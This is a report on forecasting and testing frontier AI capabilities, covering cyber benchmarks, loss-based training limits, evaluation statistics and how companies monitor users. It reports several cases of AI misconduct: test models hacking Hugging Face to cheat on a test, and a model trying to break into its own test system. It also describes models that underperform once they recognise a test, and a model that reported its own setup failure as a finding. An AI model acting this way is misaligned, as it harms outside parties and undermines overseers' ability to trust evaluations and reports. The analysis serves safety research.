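Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a version of its index for exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Both estimates are subject to the scale's problems, but individual results support them. On a test by the security firm Irregular that requires an attack from start to finish, Mythos Preview succeeded in 29% of attempts, compared with 17% for Claude Opus 4.8 and none for Gemini 3 Pro. In one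 of AISI's simulated networks, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model had ever completed it.

Some people had disputed the leap because they saw little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI found that the models looked similar because several of the benchmarks were too easy to separate them and some of the results came from an earlier snapshot of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave to its partners was much stronger. A developer that relied on tests of an early snapshot could therefore underestimate the model it releases, even if the tests were good.

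Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws in practice. The number of serious flaws publicly recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million worth of use of the model, and a sharp rise in spending on older models might also have produced much of the increase. The security startup AISLE had reported that even some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. When the maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, tried the new model, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Their lead developer saw no evidence that it found more than earlier tools had.

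Curl was a hard and perhaps unfair test, because its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI tools and there may have been little left to find. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model as highly as elite security researchers, though the model found no entirely new classes of flaw. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably mostly that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. That could still matter a great deal, because people have to check what the model reports.

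### Did Anthropic see it coming?

A model can be far ahead of a public trend without surprising its developer, who knows how large the model is and how it was trained. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argued in *Claude Mythos #3* that Anthropic's Mythos was consistent with the trend, given its larger size and the time that had passed. He thought the real change was that companies could again build larger models successfully. Anthropic would have known this well before anyone outside the company.

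There were public warnings as well. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes sophisticated hacking skills in models throughout 2025 and a notable jump with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic itself introduced Mythos Preview as a leap in skills that models had been showing for a year.

Anthropic's own experiments suggest that this was the kind of ability developers can forecast. Earlier models rarely built an exploit that let them run any program on the target, while Mythos Preview often did. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 worked for exercises that smaller models could already solve occasionally. Because models before Mythos Preview had occasionally built such exploits, a developer could at least have tried to predict when models would start building them often.

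It would also help to know whether Anthropic trained the model to hack, since a company would hardly be surprised by a skill it trained for. If the skill instead came from general improvements in programming and reasoning, any company that builds a good enough coding assistant should expect it to be a capable hacker too. High scores are compatible with either explanation. So is the improvement in OpenAI's models at hacking in the same months, since both companies may have trained for it. A skill that came from general improvements is more troubling for a forecaster, because it would not appear on a list of the skills the company set out to teach.

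### Whether the Hugging Face break-in was foreseeable

OpenAI acknowledged on July 21, 2026 that models it was testing were behind the break-in at Hugging Face, as Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger model that OpenAI had not released.

Epoch AI argued the next day, in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), that nobody should have been surprised that they could do it. In several independent benchmarks, frontier models had already found flaws in real software and used them against realistic systems. AISI had found that both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, could consistently take over a simulated company network, which it estimated would take human experts several days. Irregular had seen GPT-5.6 Sol find previously unknown flaws in widely used software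 during a test.

Epoch AI makes a strong case on the narrow question of whether the models could carry out such an attack. Its argument deserves some suspicion because it was made the day after the break-in by a group that compiles the benchmarks in question. But the test results existed before the break-in, and they covered the same skills and one of the same models. OpenAI was also running a cybersecurity test at the time, which a company does only if it thinks a model may have some ability to hack.

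People could foresee the break-in because they had tested finished models, though not the unreleased one. That does not show that anyone could have predicted the ability before the models existed. On Epoch AI's index of hacking skill, both Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol were far above the earlier trend. Epoch AI also accepted that the details of the incident would have been hard to predict.

Benchmarks are a better guide to what the models were able to do than to what they chose to do. The models attacked an outside company to cheat on a test, and a high score for hacking does not show whether a model will hack when nobody asked it to. AISI had reported a hint of this behavior when a model that was accidentally given an impossible challenge tried to get into the system running the test, setting off a security alert. A careful reader might have taken that as a reason to strengthen the security around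 such tests, but one incident does not show how often to expect another.

### Pachocki and Kaplan on limiting loss

Developers who cannot predict which abilities will come next might still agree to slow down when a model is about to become much stronger in general. On November 22, 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested using pretraining loss to judge when that is. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argued that most methods in modern AI merely harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, so developers should track progress in prediction.

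A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as unsure about the next token as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones. Loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so a perplexity of 2 corresponds to a loss of about 0.69. Pachocki expected "further transformative capabilities" when OpenAI's models reached a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. These figures are much lower than those in the published scaling laws for web pages because OpenAI measured them on its own computer code, which is more predictable than ordinary prose.

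In a post quoted in Davidmanheim (2026), *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote of capabilities in future models, "I don’t know what those capabilities will be", and added that developers might not be testing for them yet. He proposed that companies agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they reached a specific milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. This is unusually direct testimony for the claim that developers cannot predict particular abilities, because it comes from within a leading company and concerns models that the company expects to build.

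OpenAI also published the losses of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.90 to 0.70 would have taken about nine years at the old rate but takes about 15 months at the new one. A scaling law can forecast the loss of a model whose size and training data are known, but this change shows that a forecast of when a company will reach a given loss can be off by years. The acceleration may be partly an artefact, since OpenAI acknowledged that it had only a small amount of text for the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord raised this possibility, but Mowshowitz doubts it.

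Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the data, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. Kaplan's main objection was that loss leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures that Kaplan gave for four OpenAI models, scored on Anthropic's version of the capability index:

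| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost identical losses, yet their scores differ by up to 22 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, though their scores differed less, at 130, 133 and 140.

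Lewis's objection to capability scales barely weakens this argument. Kaplan only needs o3 to be more capable than GPT-4.5, not for the 22 points to measure a definite amount of capability. The three-point gap between the first two Sonnets could be noise, but the larger differences are hard to dismiss as noise.

The figures also don't contradict the laboratory finding that models trained on the same data have equal abilities when their loss is equal, because that finding concerns models before reinforcement learning and Kaplan's examples are finished products. But they do make the finding much less useful for predicting what a product will be able to do. Kaplan concluded that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. A safety limit requires an upper bound, because it is meant to ensure that a model cannot do certain things.

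*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarises two further objections from Kaplan. A company could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. If companies had to limit pretraining, they would also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of teaching models to act against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

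Comparing different companies' models is harder still, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of one in eight. If one treats the word as a single token, its loss on that token is about 2.08. If the other splits the word into three tokens and gives each a probability of one half, its average loss is about 0.69, although it predicted the word no better. Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit that ignored this difference would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than they are. Several OpenAI employees replied that the figures were easy to adjust and that the company had not made a specific proposal.

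Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than their exchange might suggest, because both want other measurements alongside loss. Kaplan would add an index of finished models' capabilities, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Kaplan's clearest examples also date from a period when OpenAI's loss barely changed. Mowshowitz observed that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so almost all the progress in those years came from later stages of training. Loss has been falling quickly again since early 2026, which makes it a more informative warning than it was when o3 came out, though still an incomplete one.

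### What kind of surprise?

Mythos Preview's skill with exploits was surprising because of its timing. AISI had tested models' hacking abilities since 2023, and anyone who followed the results expected them to improve. Fable 5.2's record was also surprising because of its timing, as was the sudden fall in OpenAI's loss, if the measurements hold up. An error of seven months would be small for most technology forecasts, but it is more serious for people who maintain software. Epoch AI expects that wide access to such a model would force them to fix flaws much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks.

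The ability behind the Hugging Face break-in should not have surprised anyone who had read the benchmark results. The models' conduct was more plausibly a new kind of surprise, because the tests had measured skill and the harm came from where the models applied it. That conduct was not entirely new, though, given AISI's earlier case.

None of these cases involved an ability that nobody had thought of. That is only mildly reassuring, because the record would look much the same if such abilities existed. A capability index covers only skills that someone has already written a test for, so a model could gain a skill nobody expected without changing its score. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI development, as saying that nobody on Earth predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. Pachocki's admission about the next level suggests that OpenAI still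 can't predict this and will have to test the finished model to find out what it can do.

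## Can tests of a finished model show everything it can do?

Tests can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. When a model keeps failing a test, evaluators learn only that it rarely succeeds under the conditions they tried, but users may try more often and with better tools. Tests can also make a model look more capable than it is in practice, so an alarming result doesn't prove that the model is dangerous.

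### How a dangerous-capability evaluation works

Evaluators start by choosing a threat, such as a criminal with modest skills who uses an AI agent to take over a company's network. They work out what the agent would have to do and build tasks that require the same actions. For hacking, they can build a realistic copy of a company's network. They cannot ask anyone to make a biological weapon, so for that threat they use substitutes such as written questions, plans that experts grade, and harmless laboratory work that uses similar techniques.

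The next step is elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can. Evaluators give it tools, try different prompts and let it work for longer. They often use a version that developers have not trained to refuse harmful requests, because a refusal could otherwise be mistaken for inability. They run each task several times, since the model's output varies, and score the attempts. In a hacking task, for example, a program can check whether the model retrieved a hidden piece of text.

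Finally, they compare the score with a threshold. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports that many developers have committed to using such measurements to decide which safeguards a model needs. For example, a company might decide not to sell a model that can take over the simulated network until it adds filters against hacking requests.

Testing can go wrong at every step. Tasks that are harder than a real attack make the model look safer than it is, and easier tasks make it look more dangerous. Poor elicitation always makes the model look weaker than it is.

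### What a hundred failures prove

If a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each independent attempt, the probability that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. If p is 3%, it will fail 100 times in a row about 5% of the time. By the usual statistical standard, a model that has failed 100 times could therefore still have a true success rate of about 3%. As a rule of thumb, the highest plausible success rate after n straight failures is 3/n, so an evaluator needs about 3,000 straight failures to rule out a rate above one in a thousand.

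| True success rate | Chance that 100 tests show nothing | Chance of at least one success in 500 tries | Chance of at least one success in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 37% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 39% | almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 5% | 63% |

If a model succeeds at a task 1% of the time, there is more than a one-in-three chance that a hundred test attempts will all fail, but 500 attempts by users will almost certainly produce a success. Elaborate tests usually involve far fewer attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts at AISI's simulated network, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. A model that failed all ten attempts could still have a true success rate of about 26%.

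A model that succeeds only rarely is more worrying for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. A hacker can run an agent a thousand times and see immediately whether each attempt worked, although the failed attempts may alert the defenders. Someone following bad laboratory instructions may lose weeks on each failure without learning which step went wrong.

The calculation also overstates what the tests show, because it assumes that users will attempt the same task in the same way. A hundred failures on one task are weak evidence about a slightly different one. METR (2026) explained that showing a model to be 99% reliable would take about 300 highly varied tasks of each length, since a narrow set might leave out the kind the model fails. Ruling out a 1% success rate takes about the same number of attempts, which would have to include the approaches a determined user would think of.

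### Better elicitation finds more

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima, Gu and colleagues showed how much a model's score can depend on the prompt. When they added the words "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic problems, the score of a version of GPT-3 rose from about 18% to 79% on one set of problems and from about 10% to 41% on a harder set. The model's weights had not changed, so anyone who tested it without those words would have badly underestimated its ability to solve these problems.

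In *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) studied many techniques for improving a finished model, including better prompts, tools and small amounts of extra training. They expressed each gain as the increase in training compute that would have produced the same improvement. Most of the techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase and some to more than twentyfold, usually for less than 1% of the original training cost. These gains applied to the tasks each technique suited, so they do not add up to a general improvement of that size. They suggest that a company should set its thresholds well below the level it considers dangerous, to leave room for improvements people discover after release.

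The performance of newer models still depends on their setup. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that models have to work out for themselves. MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building AI agents, notes that OpenAI used software that preserved the model's reasoning from one step to the next, while the older models in OpenAI's comparison worked under less favourable conditions. The setup may well be fair, because OpenAI's own products can preserve reasoning in the same way. But the comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from the software rather than the new model, or what the older models would have scored with the same software.

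Hacking agents are a less controlled example. David Slater, co-founder of the security-testing firm Armadin, said the firm's agents beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, according to *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026). This is an anecdote, and it does not separate the effect of the firm's tools from the strength of the underlying models, but it does show how quickly a small, motivated team can reach the top of published tests.

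A mistake in a test's setup can look like a lack of ability. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI asked GPT-6 Astra to run a small experiment on other models. Astra allowed those models so little text that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported the failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Human evaluators can make the same mistake, and it is harder to notice in a safety test because people hope the model will fail.

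### Measuring ability by the length of a task

METR has the best-known method for comparing models over many years. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. One task, which takes a person three seconds, is to pick out a certain type of file from four names. Another, which takes eight hours, is to make a program for testing financial trades run much faster. They timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks, in more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours.

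They then had each model try each task about eight times, counted an attempt as a success if it reached a human standard, and fitted this curve:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, β is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the S-shaped function that Epoch AI also uses in its capability index. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. METR stresses that the horizon measures how much human work a model can replace, not how long it can run by itself. Models usually finish tasks much faster than people do.

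A model's 50% horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, can overstate what the model does dependably and understate what a patient attacker can get from it. In the original study, the tasks that models completed 80% of the time were four to six times shorter than those they completed half the time. If the ratio is five, a model with a 16-hour horizon should complete a one-hour task 92% of the time, a 40-hour task 31% of the time and a 160-hour task 12% of the time. A 12% success rate would be too low for an employer but might be enough for an attacker who can try ten times, because the chance of at least one success would be about 72% if the attempts were independent.

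METR estimated in March 2026 that an early version of Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Tokenfeed's *the benchmarks have blinked first* notes that the upper figure reflects the limits of the test rather than the model. To find a model's horizon, evaluators need many tasks that are too hard for it, and METR had few. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged that most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less. Testing an early version probably lowered the estimate too, since Epoch AI found the released version much stronger at hacking.

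The estimates were already becoming unstable with Claude Opus 4.6. METR put its horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker said that adding or removing a single task might have changed the result to 8 or 20 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

There is some evidence that 16 hours was too low for Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported that the model succeeded on two of three AI research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites this result and suggests that the true horizon was probably above 40 hours. Three tasks are far too few to establish that, but a horizon above 40 hours is within METR's interval.

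### How far to trust the time horizon

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the estimate for any one model. METR usually treats the average time of the people who completed a task as the task's exact length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in those times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times could move individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Accounting for people who tried and failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, which suggests that METR's figures may be somewhat low.

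Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at Berkeley, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for models, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis's objection to capability indices applies here too, because equal steps on the scale need not be equal steps in ability. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human timing and used an expert's estimate. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, adds that such estimates are more common for the longest tasks, which now matter most.

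A model's horizon in software is also a poor guide to its horizon in other work. In a follow-up study, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to use a computer by looking at the screen. It estimated Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. A long horizon in programming is therefore relevant evidence about a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, but very weak evidence about its ability to do laboratory work.

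Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that horizons are misleading even for research in software. Naam compared estimated horizons with OpenAI's and Google's figures on how their own staff used AI. For tasks completed 80% of the time, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are uncertain because Naam derived the horizons from scores on Epoch AI's index instead of using METR's measurements. Much of the difference may also come from whose time is counted. When Kwa and colleagues tried real tasks from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the models' results matched the contractors' times. Even so, a gap this large is a good reason not to assume that a model with a 16-hour horizon can do any two-day job.

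### When the tests run out

A benchmark is "saturated" once the best models solve nearly all of it. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, and 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. A model that can only just solve every problem on a test gets the same perfect score as one that could solve much harder problems.

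Slater told Axios that by late 2025, before most of the models of 2026 existed, Armadin considered the public hacking benchmarks "totally saturated" and "useless". Constantin reported in July 2026 that US agencies had until August 1 to set up a classified process for measuring frontier models, as the existing tests were losing their value. Stanford's *AI Index* for 2026 warned that evaluations meant to last for years were becoming saturated within months.

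While a model fails easy hacking tasks, its developer can reasonably argue that it is too weak to carry out a serious attack. Once the model passes every task, the test is saturated, and the developer has to build harder tests or argue that its safeguards will hold. A saturated test is still useful for checking weaker models, including open-weight ones, but it cannot show the upper limit of what the strongest models can do.

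Harder tests are expensive. Lee estimates that METR, which pays at least $50 an hour, would have to pay one person at least $8,000 to complete a 160-hour task, if experienced programmers would agree to do it. METR typically times about four people on each task, so one task would cost around $32,000.

METR added longer tasks in November 2026 (Kinniment et al.). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length, called the time horizon, is doubling every 3.6 months. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. At the new pace, horizons would grow tenfold in a year, and evaluators would need tasks that take a person ten weeks. Timing one person on one such task would cost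 about $20,000.

Many benchmarks also have faults. Epoch AI reviewed eight in October and judged one sound and three flawed, but there was too little information to judge the other four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*, October 23). Faults can hide a model's ability or exaggerate it. On MMLU, a once-popular test of general knowledge, about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so even a perfect model would struggle to score above 93%. An evaluator looking for rare failures or successes can easily mistake the result of a broken question for a real one.

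### Models that behave differently under test

Some models can recognise that they are being tested, and some have done worse on a test than they could have. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models were increasingly able to tell tests from real use. If models underperform when they recognise a test, this could distort results more seriously than random error does, because the results might all understate the models' abilities and more tests of the same kind would not correct them. Nobody knows how often such underperformance has hidden a dangerous ability in a frontier model.

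A test can also miss a problem because it is too short. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model that the company had trained for long tasks and given to a limited number of its staff. In use, the model failed in new ways that OpenAI's pre-release tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added monitoring that follows a whole task instead of checking one action at a time. The company said that persistence, which helps such a model solve open-ended problems, also gives it more chances to do something unwanted.

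This is good evidence that tests have missed important things. However, it concerns the model's tendencies and does not show that OpenAI had overlooked a skill. It also shows that a small internal release is useful, because the company found the problem while it could still withdraw the model.

### When tests make a model look too strong

Epoch AI also gave six models 11 tasks from its own daily work, such as designing a graphic or planning a research project, and graded the results by the standards it applies to its staff. In October 2026, the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues wrote that every one of those pieces of work would have been rejected or revised if a person had submitted it.

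*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar result from a newer round in November. None of the six models met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch AI's capability index. A top score on a general index therefore does not mean that a model can do a professional's work unaided.

The models did best on clearly defined tasks, like programming and data analysis, and worst where they had to use judgment. When asked for a chart in Epoch AI's style, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered one, even though it had seen many examples. METR reported a similar weakness in its November update. Its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The pattern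 makes sense because developers can most easily use reinforcement learning on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and benchmark designers prefer such tasks for the same reason.

This is only partly reassuring. An attack that depends on judgment, improvisation or physical skill is probably harder for a model than its scores suggest. But breaking into a computer is closer to the tasks that models do well, because the agent can check whether an exploit works and try again if it doesn't. A model that is poor at research can therefore still be good at hacking. The shortfall may also be temporary. Epoch AI dropped one chart-making task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt.

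### Trials with people

For misuse, the important question is how much more a person can do with the model than without it. Researchers call this difference "uplift" and measure it by randomly assigning people to work with or without AI, or with different models. Unlike benchmarks, these trials reflect the effects of people's mistakes, misunderstandings and doubts about what to believe.

Measuring how much a model helps people is simplest when the work is harmless. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a program for training models run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speedup of 1.8 times. This figure compares the two models, so it does not show how much either helped compared with no AI. It also comes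 from one research task, so it cannot be applied to a dangerous one.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested something much closer to the threat that worries governments. In this trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience tried harmless tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. Some could use AI models and the internet, and the others could use only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core sequence of tasks, so the trial found no significant benefit from AI. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but their range of uncertainty included no benefit.

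The trial is stronger evidence about physical work than any written test, and it suggests that biology test scores had overstated how much models would help novices. But so few people completed the whole sequence that the trial could have missed a modest effect. It also used models from mid-2025, and later ones may explain laboratory work better. Trials take months to plan, run and analyse, so their results usually describe models that are no longer the best. They also measure the average participant, while the danger may come from one unusually persistent person.

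### Safeguards when nobody can rule an ability out

A company can act before it has proof that a model is dangerous. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model could substantially help someone with basic technical training make a biological or chemical weapon, but it applied its stricter protections because it could no longer rule this out. In one Anthropic trial, people who had the model wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon that scored about two and a half times as high as those of people who had only the internet. Written plans may be a poor guide to success in a laboratory, but the result was high enough for Anthropic to act.

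With such a policy, the company doesn't have to treat a model's failure on a test as proof of safety. It can set a low threshold, accept some false alarms and add filters before it knows exactly what the model can do. This is sensible, especially when the possible harm is enormous, because a model that rarely succeeds at a task can fail every test and still succeed over many more attempts.

Filters also block some requests from people who mean no harm. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) found that an early set of Anthropic's filters increased the share of ordinary requests that the model refused by 0.38 percentage points and required about 24% more computing. On a service with ten million ordinary requests a day, that would mean about 38,000 extra refusals daily. Later filters have refused fewer ordinary requests and needed less computing, but a biologist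 or security engineer whose normal work resembles an attack will still be blocked far more often than most people.

A company can reduce this drawback by giving trusted users a less restricted version. *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026) describes how Anthropic did so in November 2026, when it put the safeguarded Claude Fable 5.2 on general sale and kept Mythos 5.2, its counterpart without the safeguards, for vetted groups. But vetting takes time, and a small organisation that defends its own software may find it harder to qualify than a large one. If the company turns it away, the organisation loses help that might have made its software safer.

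When developers apply safeguards as a precaution, because they can't rule out a dangerous ability, tests become less useful as models improve. If a developer can never again rule out such an ability, every new model will need the strictest safeguards, whatever its test results. The developer would then need evidence that the safeguards work.

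## What do AI companies see of the people who use their models?

Some of that evidence has to come from watching people use the model. A company can store everything people type into its app and scan it all with software. It knows much less about who they are, why they want an answer and what they ask other companies' models. Noticing a dangerous user helps only if somebody acts, and in the best-documented failure so far, OpenAI noticed the user eight months before the attack.

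### The path of a request

If someone with an individual ChatGPT account asks how to hide a rifle under a coat, OpenAI already has the details they gave when opening the account, and a payment record if they have a paid plan. The request also carries technical data, such as the network address it came from. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how the company used such data to trace accounts to individual researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. But a company may still lack basic facts about its users. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) explains that the company does not ask for users' gender and has to guess it from their names.

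The model answers or refuses each request, and automated systems check the conversation. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories such as threats of violence, and tools that compare uploaded files with known harmful material or look for blocked terms. Most requests get only these automated checks. If the software flags a conversation, a trained reviewer examines it along with the surrounding messages and the user's earlier behaviour, because the software may miss the context. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, ban the account or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. OpenAI says it notifies the police when it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

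Police generally see nothing of what users do unless they ask. OpenAI gives governments user data only under valid legal process or in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2025). Between July and December 2025, it received 309 government requests and disclosed data from at most 392 accounts, including the content of conversations for 84 of them. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the start of that period, so the company makes nearly all the decisions about which users are dangerous.

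### Gaps in the records

When a firm builds a chatbot on a developer's API, the developer's customer is the firm. The developer may see the text of each request, but the firm knows who typed it. Some customers also have "zero retention" agreements, under which the developer does not keep the text. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic analyses conversations with Claude. Anthropic's safety staff examined part of the API traffic but left out certain accounts, including those of trusted organisations with zero retention agreements. A hospital or a bank might refuse to use the model without such an agreement, but the agreement also gives a malicious employee, or an intruder using the organisation's account, more privacy than a user on the free plan.

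Resellers also hide users from AI companies. Anthropic does not offer commercial access to Claude in China, so AI companies there have bought it from proxy services, which open accounts under false pretences and resell access. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, some on its own API and some on other companies' cloud platforms. The network replaced accounts that Anthropic banned, and it mixed requests from AI companies with those of unrelated customers. One account could therefore carry requests from many people, and a single customer's requests could be spread across hundreds of accounts.

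A harmful project can also consist of requests that are each harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and back up its conclusions with complete reasoning. Anyone might write that prompt, but when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations, somebody is probably collecting the answers to train another model.

Companies can detect that kind of project by its repetition, but many other projects don't require repeated requests. A hacker could ask one company's model for a program that lists the machines on a network, another for help with a login script and a third for a way to compress large files. Each request looks like ordinary maintenance. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledged that they could miss misuse spread across several models. Companies can share information, and Anthropic says that industry partners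 who had seen the same actors helped it confirm who was behind some of the copying. Sharing works best once somebody is already suspicious, and less well if the hacker uses a downloaded model for the most incriminating step, because no company then has a record of it.

### How Clio summarises conversations

No team of people could read everything that users write. By July 2025, people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week. Tamkin and colleagues built Clio so that a model could do most of the reading and Anthropic's staff could look for patterns without opening individual conversations.

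Clio first has a model summarise each conversation, for example by stating what the user wanted done. Another model turns the summary into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the embeddings into groups. It starts with k points, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each point to the middle of its group and repeats until the groups stop changing. In symbols, it tries to minimise

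Σ ‖x_i − μ_c(i)‖²

where x_i is the embedding of conversation i and μ_c(i) is the centre of its group. A model then writes a title and description for each group and arranges the groups into a hierarchy. An analyst can start with "writing assistance" and work down to something as narrow as help with a dark comedy.

Clio has several privacy protections. The model leaves private details out of both the summaries and the descriptions. Clio drops any group that comes from too few accounts or conversations, and another model then checks the remaining descriptions and removes any that contain private information. When Tamkin and colleagues audited a run on 5,000 conversations, they found no private information in the final groups. They also tested Clio's accuracy on almost 20,000 invented conversations whose topics they knew, and it recovered the right categories 94% of the time, compared with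 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

These protections are weaker than a mathematical guarantee. Some statistical methods can limit how much anyone learns about an individual from published results, but Tamkin and colleagues found them hard to apply to written descriptions and relied on tests instead. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) is about how an attacker could extract private information from Clio's output.

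The protections also apply only to research. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a few authorised employees can link the results to accounts. Clio found a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. None of their conversations broke the rules, so checking each one separately would have given no reason to flag it. Clio also found people reselling access to Claude.

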